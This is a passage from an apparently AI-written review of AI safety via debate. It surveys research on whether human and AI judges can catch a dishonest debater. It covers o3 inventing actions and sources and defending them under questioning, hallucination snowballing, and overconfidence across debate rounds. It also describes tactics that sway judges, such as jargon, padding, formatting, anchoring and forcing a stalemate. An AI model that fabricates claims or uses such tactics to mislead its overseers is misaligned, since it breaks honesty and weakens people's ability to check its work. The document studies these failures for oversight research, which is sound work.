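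A debater defending a conclusion is in a different position from a suspect describing past activities. *All mouth and trousers?*, a study of people who lied about their opinions, suggests that details about opinions are probably easier to invent than details about past activities, and harder for investigators to check. The number of details was a weaker sign of lying in that study. A debate about statistical methods is probably closer to a discussion of opinions, since the defender can always find another reason to distrust a record. A debater also faces repeated challenges, whereas the Amsterdam participants wrote one statement and answered no questions about it.

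The lie-detection research therefore suggests that dishonest debaters will avoid details that could expose them. It does not show that they will say more. In the wage study, the defender gives the official plenty to check but never a list of the 100 people's employers, which an honest defender with the same story would want to produce. Counting checkable details would miss this omission, because many of the details the defender does give are checkable but irrelevant.

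The critic may do better by looking for contradictions. For police interviews, Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting the person give a free account first, then introducing independent evidence late and gradually. The critic in the wage study did something similar by mentioning the tax returns only after the defender had committed to the software story. If the critic had mentioned the returns at the start, the defender could have chosen a story that fit them.

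### AI models that add to their errors

An AI model can build on a false statement even when nobody challenges it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT on questions that were hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 9,677 = 13 × 745 as the reason. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no.

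Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own explanations when it saw them alone, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to avoid these claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made them because training teaches a language model to continue a text consistently, and the text already contained the wrong answer. Asking the models to reason before answering made them wrong much less often, but when GPT-4 was still wrong, it made false claims of this kind about 95% of the time.

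These models are long out of date, but the pattern persists in some newer ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim followed another in long answers from small open models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer errors overall, as the chance of an unsupported claim following a supported one was 29%, compared with 74% in the smallest model.

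The later errors were also harder to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model gives answers with different meanings on repeated attempts. This measure was about 30% lower for the unsupported claims that followed the first one in a run. If this carries over to debate, a judge could not rely on a debater to sound less sure as its supporting claims get further from the truth. However, the models in this study were far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody was questioning them.

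A debater assigned the wrong side is in a similar position to a model that has already written a wrong answer. Both have to continue text that commits them to a false conclusion, and a consistent continuation will tend to support that conclusion. Unlike GPT-4 in the prime-number test, the debater also has instructions to win.

### Elaborating and conceding under questioning

Questioning can make a model add invented support. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it had not, and defended those claims when users questioned them. Users found similar behaviour in the released version, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user asked how likely a reserve candidate for a Fulbright scholarship was to get funding. The model said about one in three and, when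 asked for sources, cited private chats and in-person question sessions, among others. The user could not check these, so the challenge had added several doubtful claims to the first. Another user reported that o3, when questioned, admitted it had invented details about an Airbnb host. These anecdotes show that o3 sometimes adds doubtful support when challenged and sometimes admits the invention, but not how often it does either.

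Some later models more readily admit what they cannot do. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which models lacked a tool they needed. Earlier models frequently invented results, as if they had run a program or searched a database. Claude Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. But in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models fabricating information during its tests, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

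Developers can also train a model to concede. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it had broken the rules. In five tests for invented statements, the model made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without admitting it in only 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to an invention it had not made. That is about a fifth of the cases in which it made nothing up, so a judge could not treat every confession as proof of a false claim. A model also cannot confess to an error it does not know about.

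Conceding too readily is a problem when the model is right. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a study of seven models whose answers could look reliable in a single exchange but become unstable after a user repeated a false claim. If an honest debater behaves this way, a dishonest one only needs to repeat its claim.

A model can also disagree so gently that the reader misses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models respond when a user's message contains a factual error. They often failed to object to errors that they could identify when asked directly. When they did object, they mixed in agreement that obscured the correction. They objected less to a false statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. An honest critic with these habits might praise the defender's attention to data quality, accept that payroll records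 can be unreliable, and only then mention that 100 people are missing. The critic might object even less if the defender cites an official standard.

Most of this evidence comes from conversations in which the model is supposed to help a user, whereas a debater has an opponent and loses by conceding. Assigning sides should therefore make an honest critic less likely to back down, but it also gives a dishonest defender a reason not to admit anything. A later section covers how training on debate verdicts changes these habits.

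### Confidence across rounds

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models became more confident of winning as their opponents challenged them. They ran 60 debates on six policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech, the model that gave it privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both models finished above 75%.

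The same thing happened when a model debated a copy of itself, so there was no reason to think one side was more capable. The average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the instructions stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0% to 57.1%, though most of that increase came before the final round.

The study does not show that the models became surer of false claims, because they were estimating their chance of winning and policy questions have no agreed correct answer. Prasad and Nguyen also had trouble establishing who had won, because AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, which justified some confidence on that side but equal pessimism on the other, so the average across both sides should still have been 50%. The models date from early 2025 or before,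 and newer ones may estimate their chances better.

People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates varied far more than the models' did, which may mean the debaters took more account of the particular debate.

These results are a problem for Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state their confidence so that opponents can attack overconfidence. If both debaters become more confident whatever happens, their stated confidence gives the judge little help in telling which case is weaker. Average confidence still rose from 63.5% to 74.2% when both debaters could see each other's estimates. Asking each model to consider explicitly why its opponent might win helped most, with average confidence rising only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

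## How judges decide when they cannot follow an argument

After the three-round exchange about the wage study, the official had confirmed three true claims and four were still unresolved. If time runs out at that point, the official still has to rule. People in this position rely on things they can assess without understanding the argument, such as how much each side said, how confident and technical it sounded, whose authority it cited and who spoke first. Confidence is a poor guide, since Prasad and Nguyen found that both models in a debate tend to become more confident that they will win. There is more experimental evidence for the other cues, from courtrooms, detective puzzles and tests of AI judges.

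### Credentials and technical language

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between judging a message by its content and judging it by shortcuts, or heuristics, such as the speaker's reputation. People rely more on shortcuts when they cannot follow the message or have no reason to try. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested whether technical language makes jurors rely more on shortcuts.

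Researchers showed 54 mock jurors from the Princeton area one of four versions of an hour-long trial video. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer, and one scientist testified for each side. The worker's scientist always gave the same evidence, but in two versions he spoke plainly ("liver disease") and in the other two he used technical terms ("hepatomegaly"). His credentials were also either prestigious or modest. The table gives the share of jurors who found for the worker.

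| The scientist's language | Prestigious credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 91% | 64% |
| Plain | 64% | 83% |

The scientist won more verdicts with better credentials, but only when he spoke technically. When he spoke plainly, he won fewer with better credentials, though that difference could easily be chance.

The verdicts alone are weak evidence because the technical versions had only 12 jurors in one group and 16 in the other, too few to support the p-value of .001 that the paper reports for the gap between them. The groups differed more clearly in their estimates of the chance that PCBs had caused the illness. After technical testimony, the average estimate was 96% when the expert had prestigious credentials and 49% when the credentials were modest. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes further research led by Cooper in which an expert's pay and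 credentials swayed jurors, again more strongly when the testimony was complex.

Technical language seems to have made jurors depend more on who was speaking. It did not persuade people by itself, since people in a pilot test rated the technical and plain versions about equally persuasive (6.8 and 6.6 out of 10). Two AI debaters may be copies of the same model with the same credentials, so a debater who wants the advantage of better credentials has to appeal to someone else's authority. The defender of the wage study does this by citing the payroll agency's standard.

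Real juries look better than this experiment suggests. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which a third were about causation and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. In other studies, judges and juries disagreed at about the same rate in complex trials as in simple ones, which suggests that confusion was not the main reason they disagreed.

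Unlike jurors in Arizona, the people in Cooper's experiment could not ask questions, heard no cross-examination and gave their verdicts without discussing the case. An official who can stop the defender and ask "Did these 100 people have jobs?" is more like the Arizona jurors than one who receives a finished transcript.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

A more detailed story can seem more likely even though every added detail is another thing that could be false. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. The rule it breaks is that the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A alone:

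P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In their best-known example, people read about Linda, who had been a politically active student, and chose which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85% of respondents chose it, as Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount. The feminist detail fits the description of Linda, and people seem to have judged how well each statement fitted instead of how likely it was.

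One objection is that people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one of the two statements, among others to rank by probability. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that, across 86 people, the detailed statement had an average rank of 3.3 and the plain one 4.4, where a lower number means more probable. The detail therefore made the statement seem more probable even when people had no plainer version to compare it with. The error became much less common when people were asked how many people fit each description, so judges may find it useful to frame the question that way.

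The defender's story about the payroll software works in the same way. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the 100 excluded records contain wrong wages for any reason. The defender then says that a software change in the spring deleted months of pay, mainly at small employers, where many participants worked. The story can be no more than 30% likely, because it is only one way for the wages to be wrong. If each of its three parts has an 80% chance of being true given the parts before it, there is a 51% chance that all three are true, and the official must still consider whether they explain the errors in the records. But the story includes a cause, a date and a place, so the official can picture it happening.

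However, added detail can sometimes justify more confidence in a conclusion. A detail that the official can confirm is evidence, and it can make the conclusion more probable even though the full story remains less probable than any part of it. If the official confirms that the software deleted pay belonging to some of the 100 people, the exclusion becomes easier to defend. In round 2, the official confirmed only that the company changed its software, which adds very little support.

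Detail also persuades people in conversations with AI models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence. The training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. No opponent challenged the claims, and the study measured changes of opinion, so it is closer to a consultancy than a debate.

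The evidence that irrelevant detail persuades people is weaker. Some research on eyewitness testimony suggested that trivial details make a witness more believable, but *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, published in Psychology and Society, cites four later studies by Bell and Jones in which minor details had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed.

### Four tactics in front of human judges

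Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these tactics in AI debate, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Each side retold the facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but could not invent any.

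For each story, Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four tactics in its accusation and rebuttal. They made two versions for each combination of tactic and side, for a total of 68 debates across all the stories. The culprit's accuser used the tactic in half of the manipulated debates and the wrong side used it in the other half, so they could separate the tactic's effect from the effect of being right.

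They then recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after removing those who read too fast or could not recall the story. Each person read one debate without seeing the original story and earned a $0.50 bonus if they picked the side that accused the culprit. Overall, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

| Tactic | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater, in points | 95% confidence interval | Judges who identified the side using it |
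|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early fact | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Fallacies | Relies on a flawed argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |

No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Verbosity came closest, with p = .052, or .209 after correcting for testing four tactics. Only about 75 people saw each tactic, and the study could not show that any worked better than another.

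The verbosity result may also reflect sound judgment. Liu and colleagues' verbose debater gave a second relevant reason, with facts to support it, and a judge could reasonably find two reasons more convincing than one. Padding in the strict sense, by contrast, adds no information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, a 2025 study of AI judges, includes a test of such padding, in which a model adds "relevant but redundant phrases" to an answer.

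The 8.6 points are half the gap between the first speaker's win rate when it used a tactic (67%) and when its opponent did (50%). In the plain debates, the first speaker won 71% of the time. Taken at face value, the tactics helped the second speaker but did not help the first. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this difference may be due to chance, but the size of the benefit for any one debater remains uncertain.

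### What noticing the tactic achieved

Most judges did not recognize the manipulation. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain debate. Only 30% could say which side had used a tactic, and 11% could name the tactic. Judges who were familiar with a tactic were no less susceptible to it.

The 88 people who correctly identified the side using the tactic voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This gap may not mean that training judges to spot such tactics would help, because Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict. Some people may have rejected a side first and then named it as the biased one. Those who identified the side using the tactic were also hardly any better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), which is unsurprising because that side was right in half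 of the debates.

What judges paid attention to may matter more. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for everyone else. In one story, a thief wearing high heels stole a necklace and left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect was a colonel with large coat pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts on this story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest, many of whom reasoned that the colonel had the opportunity and somewhere to hide the necklace. But citing physical evidence did not help in the missing-quarterback story, and hardly anyone cited it in the two hardest stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence still voted for the side using a tactic 69% of the time.

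Speaking order appeared to matter even more than the tactics. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the first two were easier. People who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in those two stories, and 51% and 29% in the others. Four stories are too few to tell whether order or difficulty caused the gap.

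Liu and colleagues also chose debates likely to show an effect. They tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. They told the debaters which tactics to use, so the study cannot show how often debaters would adopt them unprompted. Because they left the other side's speeches unchanged, opponents could not point out that a debater was using jargon to obscure their argument.

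The debates also did not overload judges the way the wage debate does. The longest had roughly 830 words, judging by the study's minimum reading time. Judges were right only 51% of the time overall, with or without a tactic, so many were probably close to guessing. They are therefore a fair stand-in for a judge who cannot follow an argument, but their difficulty came from a hard puzzle rather than an argument that kept growing.

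### Length and format in front of AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and early ones had a reputation for preferring long answers, a tendency known as verbosity bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models for this bias, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model compared pairs of answers to the same questions. The researchers measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for every model, which they describe as a large fall since studies from 2023.

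*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) got a very different result by using pairs of answers that differed only in length. Soumik had 50 answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

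| AI judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for formatted text over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model's age does not explain why their results disagree, but the tests measure different things. In ordinary pairs, one answer is usually better, and the difference in quality can matter more than the difference in length. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that judge spoken answers. All of them preferred the longer of two equally rated answers, but this preference mattered mainly in close cases, so it barely changed the overall ranking of systems.

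The correlations Norman and colleagues report are also oddly low. Longer answers are often more complete, so a good judge should choose them somewhat more often. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A correlation near zero in every model may mean that the measure missed part of the relationship. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and that others could bring the bias back.

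So newer models probably favour length less when one answer is clearly better, but the evidence does not show that they ignore length when they cannot tell which answer is better. A dishonest debater tries to create that uncertainty. A later section covers critics that learned to exploit it during training.

Format had a larger effect than length in Soumik's test. Four of the five AI judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and other formatting to plain prose with the same content. On 30 pairs of such texts, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. A debater could exploit this preference without adding any claims.

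Neither study tested whether AI judges defer to authority. The closest evidence comes from the six AI judges that Liu and colleagues used to select their debates. In 192 cases, a judge had voted against one side in the plain debate and then saw that side use a tactic. The judge switched to that side in 97 of those cases. Jargon changed 23 of 48 verdicts, and verbosity changed 25.

These figures overstate the effect, because Liu and colleagues discarded any debate in which a model switched in the opposite direction. If a model's verdict changes at random, this procedure keeps only the changes that look like successful manipulation. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of its 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 4, although the two models came out about a month apart. A recent release date therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist these tactics.

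### Human and AI judges on close decisions

AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have picked each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19 points. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when it repeated the test, which shows that a judge can be very consistent because it repeats the same mistake.

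Position mattered more when the task was harder. Swapping the order changed a typical model's verdict 9% of the time on the easier set of questions and 17% of the time on a set that included difficult mathematics and coding. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 8% to 25%. This fits the idea that a judge relies more on irrelevant cues when it cannot work out the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on the harder set, perhaps because those questions have definite right answers that strong models can find.

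People also judge inconsistently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers that were close in quality because a single model had written them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their preference in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases when the order of the answers changed. Human judges changed theirs in about a third of complex cases. In a separate test, graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes per close comparison and 7.3 minutes per easier one.

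One practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer can run the same judge twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. A human judge would remember the first reading. Reversing the order removes the effect of position, but not a bias toward jargon or formatting, which would affect both verdicts.

### When complexity backfires or settles nothing

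Complexity sometimes makes a debater less likely to win. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often than the padded one, but by only six pairs out of 50. In the PCB trial, the scientist with modest credentials won 64% of verdicts when he spoke technically and 83% when he spoke plainly. The groups were small, so this difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, jargon is risky for a speaker whose authority the audience does not already accept.

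Confusing evidence can also make people distrust both sides. Hans describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which some mock jurors heard a second expert criticise the first. These jurors became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the first expert's research was good, and no better at telling good research from bad. A judge who reacts this way treats the critic as one more witness to believe or doubt and doesn't check the criticism.

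An undecided judge can be almost as useful to a dishonest debater as a persuaded one. Suppose a judge who can follow the argument would rule for the honest debater 90% of the time. If the dishonest debater makes the argument impossible to follow and the judge ends up guessing, the dishonest debater's chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%. The same thing can happen in training. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, eight verdicts that split four to four give each side a reward of 0.5. A debater with a false answer would usually get much less from a judge who understood the debate.

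Letting the judge declare a tie would not remove this incentive if a tie still scores higher than a loss. Helping the judge decide consistently might do more. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges often applied different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When the judges first wrote down their own criteria, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16%. In the wage debate, the official could write "Did the 100 people have jobs?" before reading the first speech and rule on that question alone. This would stop the defender from winning with arguments about software and tax rules, provided the official knew enough at the start to pick the right question.

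## Whether an opposing debater repairs the judge's errors

In the wage study, the critic can supply the right question, so the official does not have to pick it alone. The critic can also say that the software change is irrelevant, which would save the official from working through everything the defender said about it. But a critic can object to a sound report too, so the official has to check each objection.

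Several experiments have measured how much an opposing debater helps the judge. The debaters were people or AI models instructed to argue, and none had been trained by reinforcement learning on judges' verdicts.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The best early results came from questions about stories that the judge had not read. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% in consultancies. Debaters could use up to 250 of the 750 characters in each turn to quote the story, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that judges knew they were genuine. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Much of what the opponent contributed was therefore evidence that the other side would have left out.

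Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 debates that judges got wrong, sometimes finding several causes in one debate. The honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46% of these debates, and the judge missed a clear argument in 38%. Only one debate (4%) was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. But these debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and judges lost points for every extra round, so a debater had little time to wear the judge down.

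Michael and colleagues warn that on other questions, the best strategy for both sides may produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, ending the debate in a stalemate. They hope the judge would then at least report being unsure. Their own judges did not do this reliably. When the judges reported at least 95% confidence after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models and still hid the stories from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

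These debaters could also quote the story, and a program checked each quotation. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments than when it saw both arguments and quotations, and much more accurate when it saw only the quotations. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The equivalent in the wage study would be a tool that displays rows of the payroll file, so that the official can see the $200 wages without trusting either side's description.

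Khan and colleagues also removed most of the opportunity to win by writing more. In a trial tournament, debaters who wrote 300 words per turn beat those who wrote 100, because the AI judge favoured length even when the arguments were worse. The researchers then limited debaters to 150 words per turn and the whole transcript to 900, and the 88% result comes from debates under those limits.

### Questions where nothing is hidden

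A judge who can already see all the evidence gains less from an opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Some were about articles hidden from the judge, and the others were about mathematics, code, logic or images, with all the material visible to the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only with the hidden articles. On the other questions, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters became less accurate. Even for the hidden articles, giving the judge the article worked better than any debate.

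Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When a lone adviser chose wrongly, judges usually accepted its answer. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of these errors but also rejected more correct answers.

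An opponent who helps the judge catch more of an AI's errors, but also leads it to reject more correct answers, can leave overall accuracy unchanged or lower, because a capable AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and the opponent leads the judge to catch an extra 30% of its errors and reject an extra 6% of its correct answers. The judge's accuracy rises by 4.8 percentage points from the errors it catches and falls by 5.0 from the correct answers it rejects. Someone who mainly wants to catch wrong answers, as in the wage study, may still want the opponent.

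### People judging short debates

The clearest recent evidence that debate helps human judges when no text is hidden from them comes from an experiment with 507 people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides of questions about science and technology. In one debate, the honest debater said the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The dishonest debater said the government had only funded research and then lost interest, and could not have banned something that did not exist. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976.

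Each person chose between the two statements before and after reading a debate or taking part in a consultancy.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy misled more. Of those who began with the right answer, 44% gave it up after a consultancy, compared with 11% after a debate. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, although their accuracy did not improve.

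The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. A simple test of the final accuracies, 57.6% against 48.8%, gives a p-value of about .25, so that gap alone could be chance. Debate also left many errors in place. People who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked, were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it.

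Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which is room for 12 claims at 25 words each. The defender in the wage study had already made nine claims after three rounds and still had new ones to add. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when a debater can keep adding material. The questions were also simple in structure, and most depended on whether some technology existed. An honest debater could often answer with a single fact, such as the existence of Concorde, which is not possible when the dispute is about a statistical correction.

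### More judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

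Voting removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2p).

For p = 57.6%, this gives 61%. But for p = 44%, it gives 41%, because voting strengthens whichever answer most judges favour. In the experiment, groups in which most members started with a false belief about the topic were right only 42% of the time after the debate. Adding judges would therefore help when one official misreads a table that others read correctly, but not if the defender's account of missing data confused most officials in the same way.

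### AI judges that stop checking

AI judges in the same study gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that may be due to chance), and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Voting among AI judges did not significantly improve results. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the facts and so had little to learn, while the small ones could not evaluate the arguments.

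*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Its experiments used programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic said whether it was correct and why, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether to accept the solution. In the consultancy condition, the proposer explained its solution and there was no critic.

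The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 60% of the time but score only 0.38. The table shows the change in this score due to debate, in hundredths, and how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

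| Debaters | Judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that these judges treated criticism as testimony to summarise. An official who behaved this way would write that the critic had raised concerns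 about missing participants and the defender had responded, but would not look up what the 100 people earned.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show which one mattered more. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, and those for the programming problems come from a small sample of transcripts.

Even a judge that appears to check may be following the critic. In a follow-up that added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*) compared cases where the critic was right with cases where it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it labels correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably just "rubber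 stamping" much of the time.

A dishonest critic could easily mislead a judge like this, though a dishonest proposer would struggle to. The experiment did not expose that weakness, because the critic could agree with the proposer instead of attacking a solution it thought was correct. One commenter on the follow-up objected that the method was closer to "a scaffolded grader," meaning a single evaluator with some extra help, than to an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. Neither side had much reason to overwhelm the judge with detail, so the gains may not carry over to debates where one side does.

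### What further rounds add

If a critic's objection helps the judge, a longer exchange might help more. The follow-up by Elasky and colleagues allows a comparison of macro-F1 scores across four versions of the same task, in which the judge saw different amounts of argument.

| Task and debaters | Solution only | Solution and proposer's explanations | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
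|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
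| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On the mathematics problems, letting the proposer explain its solution lowered every judge's performance by 0.07 to 0.11, because judges agreed with wrong solutions more often. A full debate with gpt-oss-120B only restored the judge's performance to its level before any argument, and with the smaller Qwen debaters, performance stayed below that level. Part of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy therefore comes from undoing the harm done by the proposer's explanations.

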